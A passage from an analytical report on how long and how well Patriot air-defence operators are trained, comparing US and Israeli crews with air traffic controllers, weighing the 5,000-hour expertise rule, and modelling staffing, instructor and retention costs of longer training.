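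Patriot soldiers said they lacked an understanding of how the system works, and the tutorial comes closer than the other courses to providing it. But ShadowBox gives no trial results for the tutorial, and someone who has read about a failure may still miss it on a busy screen. The tutorial would probably work best as preparation for simulator exercises in which the failures occur. It would also need revising whenever a software update changed how the system classifies tracks.

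## What each kind of training costs in time and people

The decision courses in the Navy and Army trials lasted a few hours. A new Patriot operator trains for most of a year, so a short course on how the system fails would add little to the total. Keeping people in training until they are real experts, as Hawley and colleagues proposed in 2006, would add much more.

### How long it takes to qualify

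One study compared U.S. Patriot crews with Israeli Patriot crews and with en route air traffic controllers, the U.S. civilians who direct airliners between airports. Its figures for the U.S. Patriot crews are estimates based on conversations with experts.

| Job | Time to qualify | What the time includes |
|---|---|---|
| U.S. tactical control officer | About 8 months | About four months of Patriot lessons in the officers' basic course, then as little as four months in a unit |
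| U.S. tactical control assistant | About 9 months | A 19-week course, then as little as four months in a unit |
| Israeli tactical control officer | At least 31 months | 15 months of courses and at least 16 months in a unit |
| U.S. en route controller | 28–40 months | Four months at an academy, then an apprenticeship of two to three years |

The Israeli figure of 31 months counts from an earlier point in a career than the American figure of eight months for officers. Israelis first trained and worked as assistants, and only the best went on to officer school, so the 31 months include three months of basic officer training. The American count began when the person was already on the officers' basic course.

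The gap was small for assistants. An Israeli could finish the more advanced of two assistant courses after ten months, compared with nine for an American. But Israeli courses for operators covered only the air battle, while American assistants spent more than half their school course on maintenance. When an Israeli crew stood ready for a real attack, all three people in the control station were officers. Operators also had to pass periodic practical exams, and anyone who failed came off alert duty automatically.

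The controllers' longer apprenticeship reflects a different kind of work. A controller directs real aircraft on every shift and sees the results within minutes, so a month on the job may provide far more practice than a month on watch in a quiet Patriot battery. Controllers who moved to another centre had to start their local training again, although experienced ones could finish it faster.

Hawley and colleagues compared how long each group spent in preparation, not how many errors it caught, so their figures cannot show that 31 months of training produces safer crews than nine. They did not claim that either organisation had found the right length of training.

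The U.S. Army's school courses are about as long as they used to be. Fort Sill's *AIT Advanced Individual Training* lists 20 weeks for Patriot operators, after ten weeks of basic training. Fort Sill's *ADA BOLC-B Air Defense Artillery Basic Officer Leader Course* lists 18 weeks and three days for new air-defence officers. Neither figure includes the later months in a unit, so the total time to qualify could have changed more. Hawley, however, saw no substantial increase by 2017.

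Much of the officers' course covers subjects other than Patriot. Its 697 academic hours also included leadership, planning, shooting and land navigation, according to the Fires Center of Excellence's *ADA BOLC-B Individual Student Assessment Plan (ISAP)* (2022). The three Patriot modules carried 500 of the 1,445 points. In the last practical exam, each student had about half an hour to fight an air battle, including a drill with a five-minute limit.

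Israel announced in 2024 that it was retiring Patriot, so a current Israeli figure for the system would mean little. The FAA's *The Air Traffic Controller Workforce Plan 2026* reports that new U.S. controllers progress in two to three years. That figure covers every type of facility, not only en route centres, but it is close to the 2006 figure. GAO's *Air Traffic Control Workforce* (2025) gives two to six years because it also counts the hiring process, in which medical clearance alone can take two years.

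### The 5,000-hour rule

Hawley and colleagues judged the Army's eight or nine months against a rule from Donald Norman, an American cognitive scientist. Norman wrote in 1993 that a novice needs at least 5,000 hours of practice at a complex activity to become an entry-level expert. Hawley and colleagues treated this as two years of full-time work, but that would mean working 48 hours a week without a holiday. At 40 hours a week for 48 weeks a year, it would take about two years and seven months.

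Hawley and Mares explain that the hours in the rule are cumulative and include school courses, unit training and special courses. Even if every academic hour of the officers' course counted, the course would supply only 14% of the total.

Neither Army report gives data from air-defence crews to support the number. Hawley and colleagues cite other researchers who put the requirement at 10,000 hours, and say that the requirement depends on how one defines an expert. The 10,000-hour figure comes largely from a 1993 study of violinists by the psychologist Anders Ericsson and two colleagues. The best students had practised alone for an average of about 10,000 hours by the age of 20, though each student did not have to reach that total to be in the group.

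People also learn at very different rates. In 2007 Gobet and Campitelli reported that some chess players reached master level after about 3,000 hours of practice, while others needed more than 23,000. If missile operators vary even half as much, a course of fixed length will keep some in training too long and qualify others too early.

Deliberate practice, the subject of Ericsson's theory, means working on particular weaknesses with feedback, usually from a teacher. In 2014 Macnamara, Hambrick and Oswald combined 88 studies to estimate how much of the variation in people's performance such practice explained. It explained about a quarter of the variation in games and about a fifth in music and sport, but less than 1% in professional work. It also explained much less in unpredictable activities, such as handling an aviation emergency, than in predictable ones, such as running.

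Hours of practice are a poor predictor of which trained person will be better. The studies do not show that professionals could do without practice, because nearly everyone they compared had some training, and the result for professions came from only a few studies.

Ericsson thought Macnamara's team had counted too much activity that was not deliberate practice. In 2019 he and Harwell reanalysed the data with a stricter definition and found that practice explained about 29% of the variation, or roughly twice that after correcting for measurement error. The two sides still disagree about how much practice matters, but either way the Army has little reason to count hours on watch as training, because a crew that watches correct labels for eight hours and gets no feedback on its own judgement has done hardly any deliberate practice.

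The 5,000-hour rule is therefore a sensible warning that a few months of training are unlikely to produce experts, but it is much too uncertain to use for setting the length of a course.

### Can trainers shorten the hours?

In *Accelerated Expertise* (2014), Robert Hoffman and colleagues proposed that trainers could help people gain years' worth of experience in less time. Instead of waiting for difficult cases to turn up on the job, trainees would work through cases that a trainer had collected from experts, one after another, with an explanation after each. The book was partly a plan for research, because few projects had tried this and followed trainees for long enough to see whether the benefit lasted.

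A U.S. Air Force tutoring program called Sherlock is one of the best-known successes. It simulated the equipment that technicians use to test aircraft electronics and gave them hard faults to diagnose. In evaluations around 1990, technicians who had spent 20 to 25 hours with it improved about as much as colleagues usually did in four years on the job. A later Navy tutoring program for computer technicians also produced very large gains.

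Both programs taught people to find faults in equipment when they had time to think. A missile crew may have only 15 seconds and, unlike Sherlock's trainees, may not know that anything is wrong. But scarce practice is much the same problem in both settings. Suppose a crew on watch sees one mislabelled track every 200 hours (an invented rate), and a simulator can show it three an hour. The crew would see 75 errors in 25 hours on the simulator, but would need 15,000 hours on watch to see as many.

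Those 25 hours would not replace long experience of ordinary tracks. But supervisors might learn one part of the job, recognising wrong labels, much faster than the whole job.

### Filling 100 posts

Longer training costs more than the extra months suggest, because it also shortens the time a person spends in the job. Suppose a force must keep 100 posts filled with qualified operators. Everyone passes the course, serves a fixed term and leaves. The number of people it needs follows from two formulas:

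entrants per year = 100 × 12 / (months of service − months of training)

people in training = 100 × months of training / (months of service − months of training)

A soldier who serves 36 months and trains for nine of them is available for 27. The table shows how this number changes with longer training or service.

| Months of service | Months of training | Months qualified | Entrants per year | People in training |
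|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36 | 9 | 27 | 44 | 33 |
| 36 | 11 | 25 | 48 | 44 |
| 36 | 31 | 5 | 240 | 620 |
| 72 | 31 | 41 | 29 | 76 |

Training for 31 months is impractical if people serve only three years. Each person would spend five months in the job, and the force would have more than six trainees for every qualified operator. If people served six years, the force would need only 76 trainees for every 100 qualified operators, and it would recruit fewer people each year than the force with the nine-month course. Length of service therefore matters as much as the syllabus, and an army that copied the Israeli schedule would also have to keep its soldiers longer.

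Adding two months of training is more realistic, and could leave time to teach a good deal about how the system fails. The force would need about four more entrants a year and would have about 11 more people in training. It could keep the number in training from rising if soldiers stayed for 44 months instead of 36.

About 20% of U.S. air traffic trainees do not certify at the first facility they join, according to The Spokesman-Review. If the nine-month course had the same failure rate, the force would need about 56 entrants a year instead of 44. A stricter final test would raise the number again, unless better teaching or selection kept the failure rate down. The need for more entrants gives commanders a reason to keep the pass mark low, which was one of the worries about Patriot and Aegis certification.

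### Trainees who work

Time counted as "in training" can include useful work. Israeli trainees performed other battery duties while they waited to move up. If the 620 trainees in the example divided their time like the Israeli officers, about 320 would be in units and 300 on courses. With six years' service, about 39 would be in units and 37 on courses.

The FAA's 2026 plan adopts a staffing measure that gives trainees partial credit, because they can work the positions they have already qualified on while they learn the rest. In April 2026 the agency had about 11,000 fully certified controllers and 4,000 in training. About 1,000 of the trainees had been certified before and were learning the airspace at a new facility.

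A missile battery could use its trainees in a similar way. Those not yet ready to approve an engagement could handle the radio, keep the log or watch the air picture beside a qualified operator. Hawley and colleagues think such a period helps trainees learn, because it gives them practical knowledge that no course covers. They report that FAA trainees who had already spent time in a control centre moved through formal training faster and dropped out less often.

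The saving is limited, because a battery that depends on its trainees for routine work may be reluctant to release them for lessons, and a trainee who only answers the radio learns little about classifying tracks. The FAA acknowledges the same conflict in its plan, where it promises schedules that give trainees enough time controlling traffic.

### Instructors and simulators

A course in system knowledge needs better instructors than a drill course does. A junior sergeant with a stopwatch and a checklist can see whether a crew completed a sequence in five minutes. An instructor has to understand the software, the air battle and the crew's reasoning to explain why the crew misread a track. The people who can do that are also the ones a battalion most wants on its crews.

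At the FAA's academy in 2006, practical training used about two instructors for each student. One coached, and the other checked particular skills. Many armies would find that hard to afford, but the number of hours need not be huge. Suppose each of the 44 entrants in the first example fought 40 hours of coached air battles:

44 trainees × 40 hours × 2 instructors = 3,520 instructor hours

22 crews of two × 40 hours × 1 instructor = 880 instructor hours

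If an instructor has 1,600 working hours in a year, the first arrangement takes just over two full-time instructors and the second about half of one. Preparing scenarios and reviewing the battles afterwards could easily double both figures. For a force with 100 operators, providing two to four expert instructors is a serious but manageable burden. It is much harder if the force has only ten experts and several of them are abroad.

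The FAA has money for new simulators, but it says in its 2026 plan that training capacity is still the main limit on how fast it can grow. The agency plans to add classrooms and instructors where it can. A missile unit that bought a simulator but had no one qualified to run it would get more of the free play that Hawley's team saw in 2004.

### Forgetting

Qualified operators need regular practice too. In 1998, Arthur and colleagues combined 53 studies of skill loss. After more than a year without practice, average performance had fallen by about 1.4 standard deviations, which put the average person below about 92% of people who had just finished training. Later reviews also find that skills fade without use, although the rate varies greatly by task.

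In the 1998 review, physical skills declined less than mental ones without practice. After a break in training, soldiers may therefore remember how to set up a launcher better than how to judge a doubtful track. In its certification programme, 5-7 ADA, the Patriot battalion whose training Hawley and Mares studied, called air-battle skills "highly perishable". Hawley and Mares advise units to repeat the basics if more than a month has passed between a soldier's school course and the start of crew training.

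If 100 operators each spent two hours a week in a simulator for 48 weeks, that would take 9,600 hours, or about a year's work for six people. This is small compared with having 33 people in initial training, and it helps operators keep the skills they learned in the initial course. However, the simulator sessions are easy to cancel in a busy week.

Simulator sessions do not fully solve the problem. Hawley warned in 2017 that it is hard to train people for extreme situations, which are when they have to step in.

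### Keeping people in the job

When operators leave, their crews also lose practice at working together. If two people on a crew each stay for 27 months after qualifying, with staggered dates, one of them is replaced about every 13 and a half months. After each change, the crew has to learn again how its members speak up and share the work. Teamwork training can make up for some of the lost practice, but it also takes time.

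Hawley writes that after the 1991 Gulf War the Army reduced both the experience of Patriot crews and their training, and that in 2017 soldiers were still moving to other jobs too soon. Young officers move as a normal part of their careers, because anyone who wants to command a battalion has to leave the console, learn staff work and lead larger units.

Hawley and colleagues therefore suggested treating Patriot operators more like Army pilots. Many Army pilots are warrant officers, who rank between enlisted soldiers and commissioned officers. Warrant officers can keep flying for their whole career, while commissioned pilots eventually become commanders or administrators. Hawley and colleagues had also heard, though only anecdotally, that instructors demanded more of warrant officer students.

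The staffing formulas show why such a career could pay for longer training. Suppose half of the 100 posts are for tactical control officers, and warrant officers fill them for ten years, including 31 months of training. Assistants fill the other half with 36 months' service and nine months' training:

warrant officers in training = 50 × 31 / (120 − 31) ≈ 17

assistants in training = 50 × 9 / (36 − 9) ≈ 17

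The total is about 34, almost the same as the 33 trainees the force would have if everyone took the nine-month course and left after three years, but the tactical control officers would have trained for more than three times as long. However, warrant officers are paid more, and few would spend ten years at a console without another posting. Each year away from the console would reduce the benefit.

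The Army now has a job that fits much of the proposal. The Office of the Chief of Air Defense Artillery's *Warrant Officer Information* describes an air and missile defence "tactician" who serves as a battery's tactical control officer, directs engagements for a battalion, and coaches and evaluates other soldiers. The document does not give the number of control posts these specialists fill or how long they stay in them, which would matter more than the job description.

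The FAA used a new bonus to persuade nearly 400 air traffic controllers who could have retired to stay. In the 2025 fiscal year, it hired 2,028 trainees and lost 1,460 people from its workforce, a net gain of 568. If those controllers had all left that year, the gain would have been only about 170.

### The strain on Patriot units

The U.S. Army has to train new operators while many of its experienced ones are deployed. In July 2025 its vice chief of staff, General James Mingus, called Patriot "our most stressed force element", TWZ reported. One of the Army's 15 Patriot battalions was going through a major refit, and another had been in the Middle East for close to 500 days, nearly half of a three-year term of service.

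On a long deployment, crews watch many real tracks and sometimes shoot down real missiles. But they have less time to train in a simulator, where they could get the feedback that a quiet watch rarely provides.

MilitarySpot's *Army Adds More Patriot Battalions* (2025) reported that the Army also plans to add up to four Patriot battalions, an increase of about a quarter. New battalions need experienced operators from the start, and these operators can come only from existing battalions. The expansion may therefore lower the average experience of crews throughout the force for a few years.

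A new enlisted job could help or hurt training. The U.S. Army's *Establishment of Military Occupational Specialty (MOS) 14W* (2026) created the job for soldiers who repair Patriot, the longer-range THAAD missile system and several others. An Army personnel officer told Task & Purpose that the service planned for about 300 of these soldiers, and that the jobs for Patriot operators and launcher crews would continue with slightly fewer people.

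*US Army Announces Job Specialty Changes Affecting Air Defense* (Small Wars Journal, 2026), which draws on a report by an Army association, instead describes a merger of the two existing jobs. It warns that each soldier would have to stay proficient in two complex specialities, and that crews in the Middle East may have no time to cross-train. The Army's message fits the personnel officer's account better, since the Army describes a repairer and mentions no abolished jobs, but it also criticises keeping operator and maintainer skills separate.

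If specialist repairers take over maintenance, the Army could use some of the operators' school time to teach the air battle. Half of a 20-week course is ten weeks, which is far more than any of the decision courses in the trials needed. If operators must learn a second speciality instead, they will probably have less time to learn how Patriot makes mistakes.

Small Wars Journal also says that burnout is already a serious concern among air defenders and calls for incentives to keep them. Neither it nor Task & Purpose gives a retention rate for Patriot operators, the figure most needed to work out how much training the Army can sustain.

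### Where drill is the better choice

A mostly procedural course makes sense for some forces. If a country's conscripts serve 18 months, a nine-month course would leave it with 100 people in training for every 100 qualified operators. A four-month course built around drill would reduce that to 29 in training. The crews would understand less, but the country could staff its batteries.

Drill also suits rapid expansion. Less experienced instructors can teach it, every crew learns the same sequence, and instructors can test within minutes whether a crew has learned it. In early 2023, for example, the U.S. Army taught a group of experienced Ukrainian air defenders to use Patriot in about ten weeks. A battery that loses its crew in wartime also needs replacements quickly and can't wait two and a half years for new operators to be ready.

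A force in this position can still partly protect itself against automation errors. It can put its few experts in posts where they can stop an engagement and have them write drills for the errors they know about. It can also restrict automatic mode when many friendly aircraft are flying and few missiles are likely. These measures shift part of the burden from new operators to experts or commanders, who must then be available when the system assigns a wrong label.

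U.S. policy limits how far drill can replace understanding. The January 2023 version of Defense Department Directive 3000.09, which governs autonomy in weapons, requires training that enables operators and commanders to understand how a system's autonomy works and what it can and cannot do. That understanding must hold in realistic conditions, including when an enemy interferes. The directive exempts some operator-supervised defensive systems from a special review by senior officials, but not from the training requirement.

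The 2023 directive doesn't specify a number of hours or a test of understanding. Hawley's experience suggests this could be a weakness. He wrote that Patriot had long operated under a similar requirement for "positive human control", but that nobody had clearly defined it and officials would claim to meet it with little more than "a warm body" at the console. A service could strengthen the requirement by testing whether each operator can explain why a particular label might be wrong and which reading would show the error. This would add perhaps an hour to a 20-week course.
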